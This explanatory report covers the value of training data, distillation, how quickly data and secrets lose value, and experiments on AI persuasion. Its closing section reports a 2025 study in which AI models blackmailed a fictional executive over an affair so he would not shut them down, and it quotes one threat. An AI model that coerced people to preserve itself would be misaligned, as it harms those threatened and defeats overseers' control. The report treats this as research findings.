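Developers can also create new training data by having a model write text, which is called synthetic data. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't need example answers. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, for instance by running the model's code, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

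This kind of training needs suitable tasks more than it needs text. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says that finding good prompts is often the hardest part of preparing training examples today. This is especially true of prompts that come with a carefully designed environment, such as a simulated computer system for the model to work in. A company with many such tasks may have an advantage that a competitor wouldn't get from another trillion web pages.

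### Clicks and conversations

The most detailed field evidence on exclusive data comes from web search. Google has about 90% of the world market, and its users' clicks show which results they found useful. Antitrust authorities worry that this click data keeps Google ahead, because it improves the results, which attracts more users, who produce more clicks. Google maintains that additional data improves results only modestly.

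In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal records from Microsoft's Bing to estimate how much click data improves search results. For queries that were new to Bing, they tracked how often people clicked on a result as Bing gathered more data. The click-through rate rose with the logarithm of the number of queries, so each doubling added the same small amount. They predict that if Bing had Google's data, its click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%.

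Better results may also attract few extra users. In an experiment with 2,354 people, Allcott and colleagues paid some Google users to switch to Bing and secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for part of this group. The people shown reversed results noticed that they were worse, but Bing's market share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points. Familiarity mattered more, since a third of the Google users who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it when the payments ended. In the researchers' simulations, giving Bing all of Google's click data barely changes either company's share.

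Allcott and colleagues call their analysis of data more speculative than the rest of the paper because it depends on strong assumptions. Microsoft supplied the records, three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and another has consulted for Google in litigation. Bing also already had a lot of data. Google's share of the US desktop market is about eight times Bing's, so the estimate implies a gain of roughly 0.4 points for each doubling of data. A new search engine with a hundredth of Bing's queries would then be about 3 points behind Bing, if the same relationship holds for so little data. Click data may therefore give large search companies a bigger advantage over newcomers than over each other.

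Conversations with chatbots might give AI companies a similar record, since users correct wrong answers and abandon useless ones, but there is much less evidence for this. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* describes foreign developers buying logs of other people's conversations with American models. The buyers evidently expect the logs to help, but they may care more about the models' answers than about how users reacted. The trade also shows that a company cannot fully control its conversation data, because its customers have copies.

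### Distillation

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. In the original method, a smaller model learns to match the probabilities that a larger one gives to each possible next token. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that people now use the word for any training on a stronger model's output, which is a form of synthetic data. The competitor needs neither the stronger model's weights nor its training data.

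*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, examines how much a model improves when it is trained on a stronger model's output. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, which scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition AIME. When developers trained smaller models on R1's output, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens of output are enough for this kind of training. Adding 4 billion ordinary tokens to FineWeb would lower the loss by a predicted 0.000003 under the scaling law. Text that demonstrates a particular skill can therefore improve a model far more than its share of the corpus would suggest.

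Distillation seems to improve a model's general ability less than its score on a single test. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer match a leading model's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. If so, a developer with only a tenth of a leading company's computing power would still be behind.

Several American companies complained about distillation in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic said the developers collected answers to train on and had Claude grade other models' work and write tasks for reinforcement learning. The same month,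 OpenAI told Congress that Chinese developers were combining synthetic data with large-scale cleaning and further training on preferred answers, according to a letter quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, in a letter seen by Reuters.

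Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, then made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of how they develop AI. China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, replied that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Tom's Hardware gives a possible example, citing a newspaper report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

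There are good reasons to doubt that distillation matters as much as the agencies say. They list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 that August, so DeepSeek could only have used GPT-5 for later versions. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect K3. He expects distillation to matter less over time, because imitating answers is only an early step in training and reinforcement learning contributes a growing part of the final result. He also says the strongest model is often not the best one to learn from.

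In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, an American think tank on technology competition, acknowledges that benchmark scores can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering. The report uses an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Kimi K3 is 5 points behind Claude Fable 5. SCSP also warns that the counts of exchanges come from Anthropic and that nobody has independently verified them.

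### How long a data lead can last

Distillation makes it harder to stay ahead by keeping training data secret, because each answer a company sells reveals a little of what its model learned. Competitors can also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The law offers limited protection. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that US export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorized distillation. To protect themselves, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about suspected distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

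Copying still takes time. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new training run might take, and the leading company keeps improving its own models in that time. A developer that relies on distillation alone also can't overtake the model it is copying. A company that keeps receiving exclusive data could therefore stay a few months ahead for years, even if competitors eventually copy everything it does.

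The strongest argument that a data advantage can last relies on data that keeps arriving. Once every developer has trained on the same public text, the remaining differences would come from data each company collects privately, such as patient records or tasks for reinforcement learning. A post on the technology blog Interconnected argues that large Chinese companies would cope well without distillation because they have private data of their own. It rates Xiaomi's device data and ByteDance's video data at least as highly as Apple's or Google's data, but offers no measurements.

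This argument is strongest in fields where outsiders can't find substitute data. For example, a competitor can't invent the medical histories of a million real patients the way it can design its own coding tasks. The argument is weaker for general ability, where extra data of the same kind brings diminishing returns and developers can partly make up for missing text with computing power. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier. Bing's records also suggest diminishing returns, since even all of Google's clicks would improve Bing's results only slightly.

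A company with valuable exclusive data could make distillation much harder by keeping its best model to itself or offering it only to selected customers. But it would lose some of the income that pays for chips, as well as the conversations that might have improved its next model.

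## Measurements of how fast each kind of data loses value

A company that keeps receiving exclusive data has a bigger lead if old data quickly becomes useless, because competitors can't catch up using last year's copy. The speed of decay also matters for leverage, because a blackmailer whose secret will be worthless in a month has to use it soon or find another.

### Four causes of decay

Data can lose value because the fact it records changes, because others learn it, because the target repairs the weakness, or because the target stops mattering. All four can happen to the executive's email archive. A bad quarter changes the lowest price the executive will accept. A newspaper reports the hidden loss. The company notices a break-in and resets its passwords. The executive retires and has no more contracts to award.

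Capability data loses value mostly through the first cause, because language, software and public events change and old text becomes a worse guide to new text. If others get the same text, its owner loses at most a lead over competitors. There is no target who could repair anything, since nobody can stop a model from having learned from a textbook. The closest equivalent to a target who stops mattering is a subject people no longer ask about, such as how to operate a discontinued camera.

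A large collection of text usually loses value gradually, but a password loses all its value at once. The "half-life" of a single secret can therefore only mean the time after which it has a 50% chance of still being usable.

### Old text as training data

In *Time and the Value of Data* (2020), Valavi, Hestness and colleagues measured how quickly text loses value for predicting the next word. They divided Reddit posts and comments written between 2006 and 2018 into periods. They then trained a separate small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 44.9 million parameters, on each period's text and tested each model on every other period.

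Valavi and colleagues expressed the value of old text as the amount of current text that would train an equally good model. For example, if a model trained on 100MB of posts from 2012 reaches the same loss on posts from 2017 as a model trained on 60MB of posts from 2017, the old text has an equivalent size of 60MB. They found that after about seven years, 100MB of text had an equivalent size of 50MB.

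Losing half of the effective data raised the loss by only roughly 2.5%, so the old text did not make the model half as accurate. When the loss was near 4, a change of 0.1 corresponded to about 50MB of text. The effect would be even smaller for a corpus as large as FineWeb, where doubling or halving the text hardly changes the loss.

The same insensitivity makes the half-life hard to measure, because a tiny error in the loss becomes a large error in equivalent size. Some text from 2017 and 2018 even had an estimated equivalent size larger than its actual size.

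The seven-year figure also applies only to collections of about 100MB. Valavi and colleagues prove that even an infinite amount of outdated text can be worth only a finite amount of current text. A model trained on more posts from 2012 learns more precisely how people wrote in 2012, but those posts contain no information about what happened in 2017.

Suppose that the text's age adds a fixed amount to the loss, that the rest of the loss shrinks with more data as in the scaling law, and that 100MB of old text is worth 50MB of new text. Then, by a rough calculation, 1GB of equally old text is worth about 250MB of new text, 10GB is worth about 770MB, and no amount is worth more than about 3GB. So the more old data a company has, the larger the share of its value that age removes, at least for predicting new text.

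### Stock and flow

How fast text ages depends heavily on its subject. In a companion study, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, repeated the measurement for separate Reddit communities. They assumed that value falls by the same percentage each year and calculated these half-lives:

| Reddit community | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
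| History | more than 100 |
| Relationships | 67 |
| Technology | 13 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

The monthly data covers only 2012 to 2018, so the long half-lives are extrapolations. The history figure shows only that the text lost very little value in six years. Value also doesn't always fall at a steady rate. Political posts from October 2012 lost most of their value around 2015, when discussion suddenly turned to new people and issues before the 2016 US presidential election.

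Valavi and colleagues suggest that sports text loses value faster when there are more games to discuss. This fits basketball, where teams play 82 games a season and the text has a half-life of 3.7 years, and American football, where teams play 16 games and the half-life is 6.9 years. It doesn't fit baseball, where teams play 162 games and the half-life is 5.7 years, which the researchers attribute to longer playing careers. With so few sports to compare, these explanations are only guesses.

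The half-life helps determine whether a company gains more from the data it has already collected (its stock) or the data that keeps arriving (its flow). Suppose an established company has collected world news discussions for ten years and a newcomer has collected the same amount each year for three. If data loses value at the measured rate and the remaining amounts add up, the established company's collection is worth 3.9 years of fresh data and the newcomer's is worth 2.2. The established company has more than three times as much text but less than twice as much effective data. A newcomer that collected twice as much each year would already be ahead, with 4.3 years' worth.

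For history discussions, the established company would have 9.8 years' worth of fresh data and the newcomer 3.0. Doubling the newcomer's flow of data would raise its total to only 6.0. An old collection therefore protects its owner much better in a subject that changes slowly.

These sums are only illustrative, because old and new text can help with different things. Valavi and colleagues also warn that including old data can make a model less accurate, in which case a company should delete some of it. They cite Chiou and Tucker (2017), who found little evidence that old search records improve search results. If that is right, a search company's advantage comes more from recent clicks than from its archive.

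### Eleven years of web text

Newer experiments on language models suggest that general ability hardly depends on the age of the text. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) used 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013 alone, averaged 48.5 on 22 tests of general knowledge and language understanding. A model trained from scratch on twice as much text, drawn from the whole period, averaged 50.6.

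Together, eleven years of newer text and a doubling in the amount of text added only 2.1 points. By this measure, someone who stole a copy of the 2013 web would have nearly everything useful in the 2024 web. But the tests contain little that depends on the date, and both models were small, so the experiment doesn't show how well a large model trained only on old text would write software today.

Models trained on old text are much worse at predicting new text. Li and colleagues also updated models month by month and tested them on web pages from later months. With their simplest method, the loss was 0.145 higher on average than for the model trained on the whole period. According to the scaling law, training that model on 34 billion tokens instead of 220 billion would raise its loss by about the same amount, though this conversion is very rough because the law comes from experiments on different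 text. By this measure the old text has lost most of its value, even though it has lost almost none by the other measure.

As on Reddit, the subject makes a large difference. The same models had these average losses on later text, compared with the model trained on the whole period:

- 0.175 higher for the documentation of PyTorch, a software library for building AI models.
- 0.142 higher for answers on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask for help.
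- 0.065 higher for the documentation of NumPy, an older mathematical software library.
- 0.013 higher for answers to mathematics questions.

For mathematics questions, the most useful web pages were actually the ones collected before February 2016.

This complicates the advice to delete old data. When Li and colleagues updated a model using only each month's new pages, it became worse at predicting older pages. Taking half of each update's text from earlier months largely prevented this. One method that did so, and also adjusted the weights less over time, roughly matched retraining from scratch every two years while using 2.6 times less computing power. Including old text helped with mathematics and NumPy but hurt with PyTorch, because much of it predated PyTorch. A developer should therefore keep old mathematics text but might delete old PyTorch pages.

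In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of text in three web corpora, including the educational part of FineWeb. Models did best on text from nearby years and got steadily worse as the gap widened. They also did worse at predicting later text than earlier text. A likely reason is that later pages also contain information about earlier years.

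Some of this drift has causes other than changes in how people write. Common Crawl, which collects the web pages for these corpora, began covering many more websites in 2017, the same year that Thomas and colleagues found the sharpest change in subject matter. They also found that text that appeared to be written by AI increased sharply after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Old text may therefore seem to lose value partly because of a change in which pages a corpus contains.

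A model doesn't necessarily do worse on newer tasks, either. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020, and the models did better on the later articles. They did worse on later scientific articles when predicting which papers those articles cite.

### Outdated facts and documentation

A model's knowledge of a fact can go out of date overnight. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) examines facts that change over time, such as who holds a position. A model learns who held the position when its training data ended, and may keep naming that person after a successor takes over. This mistake is easy to correct if the developer knows about it, since one sentence of context data can supply the new name. An outdated fact in the weights therefore matters less when the model can look things up.

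The documents an AI model looks up also change. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares two snapshots of the documentation for LangChain, a software tool for building applications with language models. The main collection had 11,037 documents in October 2024 and 3,628 a year later. The number of documents that helped answer a set of test questions fell from 2,000 to 921.

However, much of the information had moved to related collections, so the total number of relevant documents across all the collections compared fell only from about 3,900 to 3,700. A developer with an old copy would have many wrong file locations, but the answers in it might still be right.

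Developers need test questions to judge their models, and these questions also lose value with age. Thomas and colleagues used past scores on a programming test, LiveCodeBench, to predict how well models would do on the next month's problems. The prediction error more than doubled when the latest available score was twelve months old instead of one month old. A competitor who copied last year's test problems would know less about how its model performs now than a company that keeps writing new ones.

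### Undisclosed software flaws

The best measurements for leverage data are of zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws with no public fix. Such a flaw can give its holder leverage over any organization that runs the software. It loses value when someone else finds and reports it, and loses more as organizations install the fix.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017), of the American research organization RAND, studied more than 200 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. The data covered 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group they call BUSBY. They estimated that a flaw remained usable for an average of 6.9 years after the group found it, with a margin of error from 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5.

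The average is longer than the half-life because a few very old flaws pull it up. If a flaw had the same chance of dying every year, an average life of 6.9 years would give a half-life of about 4.8 years, and a quarter of flaws would die within 2.0 years. In reality, a quarter died within 1.5 years. This somewhat shorter time fits the researchers' observation that many of the flaws others found came to light within the first year.

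The four causes of decay appear in this data. Outsiders reported 69 of the flaws together with a security fix. Some flaws stopped working because programmers rewrote that part of the software without noticing the flaw. Another 13 may never go away, because the vendor no longer updates the product. But a flaw in an abandoned product is useless if no important target still runs the product.

Ablon and Bogart also estimated how often others find the same flaw. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stockpile. The figure was under 1% over 90 days and 40% over all fourteen years. Flaws that the group had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average, perhaps partly because the seller had other customers. One research team told the RAND researchers that a broker had resold its exploits to several buyers.

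Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an analysis of the RAND findings, cautions that the sample is small and may be unusual. It also distinguishes a flaw becoming public from a rival intelligence agency finding it and keeping it secret. The second event is the one that ends an agency's exclusive access, but it is hard to measure.

A later RAND study, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, measured lifespans from a different starting point. It examined 233 flaws that vendors had already fixed, and counted the time from the last major software release before each flaw's discovery to when the fix came out. Flaws in business IT systems had the longest average lifespan of nine product categories, at 1,115 days, or about three years. This doesn't prove that flaws now have shorter lifespans than BUSBY's did, because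 the sample excludes unfixed flaws and a flaw may be older than the release from which its lifespan was counted.

The study also estimates that, because of this decay, the US Marine Corps would have to spend between $125 million and $375 million over five years to keep at least five working cyber weapons, or $5 million to $15 million a year for each of five weapons. A state that relies on such flaws needs a steady supply of new ones, just as a company in a fast-changing market needs new text.

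AI may shorten these lifetimes. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in 2026, across every major operating system and web browser. Many were one to two decades old. Anthropic assembled a coalition of 12 partners for defensive work. If vendors fix these flaws, any spy agency relying on one will lose it at about the same time as anyone else using it.

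This casts doubt on whether the 2017 estimates still hold, but a count of discoveries doesn't measure how long the remaining flaws will last. AI could also help attackers replace the flaws they lose, which would make a stockpile worth less and the ability to find new flaws worth more. And a fix protects only the organizations that install it.

### How long people keep secrets

Insiders can reveal secrets even when no outsider is looking for them. Peter Swire, a law professor who served on President Obama's surveillance review group, argues in *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* (2015) that intelligence agencies can no longer expect their secrets to last for decades. Many employees and contractors have access to secret files, and one of them can copy a huge number at once, as Edward Snowden did at the NSA in 2013. Some people in the technology industry also see leaking as a public service.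 Swire recommends that before starting an operation, agencies consider how it would look on the front page of a newspaper.

Swire uses "half-life" figuratively and does not measure one. He writes mainly about secrets concerning an agency's own operations, such as whose calls it records. If such a secret gets out, the agency can still lose leverage, because people who learn that it is reading their messages may find another way to communicate.

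David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to put a number on leaks in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Suppose that *N* people know a secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then uses φ as a constant yearly rate. The probability that the secret has come out by year *t* is

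L(t) = 1 − e^(−φt)

He estimated *p* from only three exposed secrets: the NSA's PRISM surveillance program, unreliable forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American officials withheld syphilis treatment from Black men. His lowest estimate was about 4 in a million per person per year, from PRISM. He assumed 30,000 people had known about the program and that it had stayed secret for about six years. At this rate, a secret known to 30,000 people has a half-life of six years.

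The original paper had a mathematical error. In some of his calculations, people who know the secret gradually die, so *N* falls. Grimes multiplied the current leak rate by all the time that had passed, as if so few people had always known. Suppose that 10,000 people know a secret, that all of them are still alive after ten years, and that only 100 are alive after sixty. The original formula gives a 33% chance that the secret comes out within ten years but only a 2% chance within sixty. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out stays out. Grimes published a correction that adds up the changing leak rate over time:

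L(t) = 1 − e^(−∫φ(u)du)

The integral runs from zero to *t*. If the number of people stays constant, the two formulas give the same answer.

The small sample is a bigger problem. The FBI case, which involved about 500 people over six years, implies a leak rate per person about sixty times higher than the PRISM case does. A secret known to about 12,500 people would have a 5% chance of leaking each year at the PRISM rate, but at the FBI rate about 210 people would be enough. Grimes also chose only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look too common. On the other hand, he counted roughly the whole staff of the NSA for PRISM, and many of them probably didn't know about it, so the leak rate among those who did would be higher than his estimate.

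His figures apply even less to a secret that three people share, because a blackmailer, the target and the target's spouse have very different reasons to talk than thousands of government employees do.

### A half-life for one secret

Suppose an intelligence agency has a damaging secret about a government minister. The following rates are invented. Each year there is a 14% rate at which such ministers leave office, a 5% rate at which the secret leaks, and a 10% rate at which the target defuses it, for example by confessing. If these events are independent and any one of them makes the secret worthless, the rates add up to 29%, and the half-life is

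ln 2 / (0.14 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.693 / 0.29 ≈ 2.4 years

After ten years, the agency would have only about a 5% chance of still being able to use the secret. (If the three figures are yearly probabilities instead of continuous rates, the half-life is about 2.3 years.)

Even if the secret could never leak, the half-life would only rise to 2.9 years, because the minister could still resign or confess. If the minister had the job for life, the half-life would rise to 4.6 years.

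The calculation also assumes that the secret keeps its full value until the day it becomes worthless. But in the earlier model of blackmail, a target pays less if someone else might reveal the secret, even before anyone does. A secret can also become much more valuable if, for example, it is about a junior official who later becomes prime minister. An agency may therefore want to keep secrets about people who aren't important yet.

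### Data that lasts and data that doesn't

Leverage data tends to lose value and capability data tends to keep it, but both have exceptions. People can't replace stolen fingerprints. A genome stays the same for life and also reveals something about the person's children and siblings. Past misconduct can't be undone, although a confession can end the leverage it gives. Social attitudes can also change in either direction, so behavior that nobody minded at the time may become scandalous thirty years later.

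Some capability data, most clearly news and software documentation, loses value faster than many secrets do. The speed depends on how quickly the thing described changes and, for leverage data, also on what the target and other people do about it.

| Data | Measure of value | Decay |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, all subjects | Equivalent amount of current text for next-word prediction (Valavi and colleagues) | Half-life of 7 to 8 years for 100MB |
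| Reddit posts on history and on world news | The same measure, by community (Valavi and colleagues) | Half-lives of over 100 years and 3.0 years |
| Web text from May 2013 | Average score on 22 general tests (Li and colleagues) | 48.5, against 50.6 with newer text and twice as much of it |
| Web text, tested on later PyTorch documentation and mathematics answers | Extra loss compared with a model trained on the whole period (Li and colleagues) | 0.175 and 0.013 |
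| LangChain documentation | Documents that help answer test questions (*Still Fresh?*) | 2,000 to 921 in one year, though much of the information moved |
| Scores on programming problems | Error in predicting next month's score (Thomas and colleagues) | More than doubles as scores age from 1 month to 12 |
| Undisclosed software flaws | Time from private discovery until the flaw becomes public or stops working (Ablon and Bogart) | 6.9 years on average |
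| Flaws in business IT systems | Time from the last major release to the fix (Tierney and colleagues) | 1,115 days on average |
| A secret known to 30,000 people | Chance that nobody has exposed it (Grimes) | Half-life of about 6 years |
| A damaging secret about a minister | Chance that it is still usable (invented rates) | Half-life of 2.4 years |
| Fingerprints and genomes | Whether they still identify the person | Almost none during a lifetime |

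Most of these rates can't be compared. The figures for Reddit posts and software flaws are both seven years, but the Reddit figure describes a gradual loss that barely affects a model's accuracy. The figure for flaws is the average time until a flaw becomes public or can no longer be exploited, which often happens abruptly. The two RAND figures are measured from different starting points and cover different sets of flaws. Grimes's half-life covers only leaks, but the minister's secret can also lose its value through resignation or confession.

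Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies. World news ages much faster than history on Reddit, and web text about PyTorch becomes outdated faster than web text about mathematics. No study has measured how quickly any single collection, such as the executive's archive, loses value for both blackmail and training.

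## Controlled experiments: what personal information adds to persuasion and blackmail

Personal information can help someone influence another person by making an argument more convincing or by supporting a threat. Researchers have tested both, mostly with AI models doing the persuading or threatening. The persuasion experiments involve real people, but the models have only mild facts about them, such as their age or political party. The blackmail experiments use a damaging secret about a fictional person.

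### Knowing the person or arguing better

One large study measured the value of personal information and of a more capable model on the same scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with several statements on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation, and the difference between the two groups' final ratings shows how persuasive the model was.

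A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 moved opinions by about 10 points, while a 200-word message from the same models moved them by about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect, or roughly 4 points, remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues supplied personal information in three ways. The simplest was to add the participant's opening score and written explanation of it to the model's instructions. They also trained models on earlier conversations paired with this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they gave all of this information to a reward model, a second model that predicts how much each possible reply will change the person's mind and picks a reply on that basis.

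On average, personal information moved opinions by another 0.43 points, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. None of the three methods added more than 1 point in any experiment. Most of the other changes they tested did more:

| Change | Additional shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Give the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Train the model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
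| Let a reward model pick the replies of an open model | 2.32 |
| Let a reward model pick the replies of a leading company's model | 0.63 |
| Tell the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Use GPT-4o's March 2025 version instead of its August 2024 version | 3.50 |

Personal information therefore increased persuasion about as much as training the model with 1.9 times the computing power. One or two more factual claims in a conversation were associated with a similar increase, at 0.30 points per claim, though the claims may not have caused all of it. When instructed to argue from facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

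The reward model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations between people and GPT-4o, with a record of how much each participant's opinion changed. These records would be of little use to a blackmailer and would work just as well for training without names, but they show which replies persuade people in general. Using a reward model raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For open models, data about thousands of other people helped about five times as much as data about the participant.

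Hackenburg and colleagues found that applying a reward model to the strongest models, those from leading companies, added only 0.63 points, hardly more than personal information did. More computing power didn't reliably make these models more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. How a company trains its model after the initial training on web text seems to matter more than size, but outsiders can't see what that later training involves.

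The figure of 0.43 also excludes much of the adapting that a model does. Even a model with no advance information about a participant could read what they wrote during the conversation and answer their particular objections. This may partly explain why conversations worked better than fixed messages. The experiments show that a file on someone adds little once that person is explaining their own views to the model, but not how much it would help a campaign that can send only one message.

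### Why other experiments disagree

Other researchers have reported larger effects from personalization. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reviews the conflicting results. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 received information about the people it was trying to persuade and did better than human debaters on a wide range of political topics. But GPT-4 differs from human debaters in many other ways, so this result doesn't show how much the information contributed. Personalization also failed when people felt strongly about the issue.

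In research by Lin and colleagues, the apparent effect of personalization depended on the comparison. In three experiments, participants received arguments tailored to their stated political preferences, and a later analysis ranked personalization as the most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, one group received untailored arguments, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

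The type of information may matter as well. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT tailored messages to people's psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. People found these messages more persuasive than untailored ones, and the tailored messages made them more willing to pay or donate.

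Yazan and colleagues cite an explanation by Teeny and Matz, who argue that tailoring a message to a trait works only if the person cares about that trait. A 45-year-old accountant may not think of herself mainly in terms of her age or job, so an argument aimed at 45-year-old accountants has no special appeal to her. If so, tailoring to personality or moral values should work better than tailoring to demographics. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's reasons in the participant's own words, which is much more than demographics, and still found a gain of less than 1 point.

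Tailoring can even backfire. Yazan and colleagues told 407 people about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services, and participants decided whether to approve it. They then talked with an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued against the experts, always with the same counterarguments. For some participants, the assistant said it would base its explanations on their background, then used analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. For some, it added praise and emojis.

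The plain assistant changed participants' confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring and friendliness each made the assistant less persuasive by this measure, although the combination did not. The announcement may have drawn attention to the tailoring, or analogies from someone's hobby may have made a flood budget harder to take seriously. Participants' decisions hardly depended on which version they talked to. They knew nothing about the subject, and in every version, including the plain one, most of those who had first approved the money rejected it after the conversation.

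Live information about a person's body might be more useful for persuading them than their job or age. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew that the model sometimes received these measurements, they rated its persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it received them and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, people moved toward the model's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

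This experiment had a very small sample, and its comparison changed two things at once. The model was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone only when it also received the measurements, so these instructions could account for some of the gain. In a preliminary test, judges saw the model adapting to emotions in almost every reply when it had both the measurements and the instructions, but in only 15% of replies when it had the instructions alone. This suggests that the measurements changed how the model wrote, but Wei and colleagues never tested whether the instructions alone would have made it more persuasive.

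Personalization could also work gradually, as a chatbot accumulates information about its user. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model on five consecutive days. The model had a summary of a long survey about the person's personality, habits and life events for one group, summaries of earlier conversations for another, and no personal information for a third. Repeated use, rather than personalization, accounted for most of the change in how competent and useful people found the model and how close they felt to it. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information about themselves, which might matter to a company that wants to collect more of that information. But the study tested friendly advice rather than persuasion.

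Nearly all of the information in these experiments would make poor leverage data. Most people don't hide their age, party or occupation, and they share each with millions of others, so in the earlier model of a threat, the target's loss from exposure would be about zero. No experiment here gave the model a secret that a participant wanted to keep, such as a diagnosis or an affair, and a university ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. The small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found is good evidence against the idea that a company with a basic profile of every voter could easily talk them all into anything, but it is almost no evidence about how much leverage a stolen medical file would give.

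### An affair in the company's email

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators tested what AI models would do with an invented person's secret. They started with Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's leading model at the time, and later extended the test to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Nolan (2025) describes the setup in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. The model worked for a fictional company and had access to its emails, from which it could learn that somebody was about to replace it and that this person was having an affair.

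In the later version, the person was an executive called Kyle Johnson, who planned to wipe the model at 5 p.m. that day. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* quotes part of a message in which Claude threatened him with sending details of the affair to Rachel Johnson, to a colleague and to the board. The message ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

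Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. According to The Decoder, Opus 4's figure comes from a text-only version of the test, and the researchers had tailored the scenarios to Anthropic's models. VentureBeat reports rates of 65% to 96% for leading models that faced both a shutdown and a conflict between their goal and the company's plans. Some models also attempted blackmail without such a conflict, when they were due to be replaced by a better model with the same goal.

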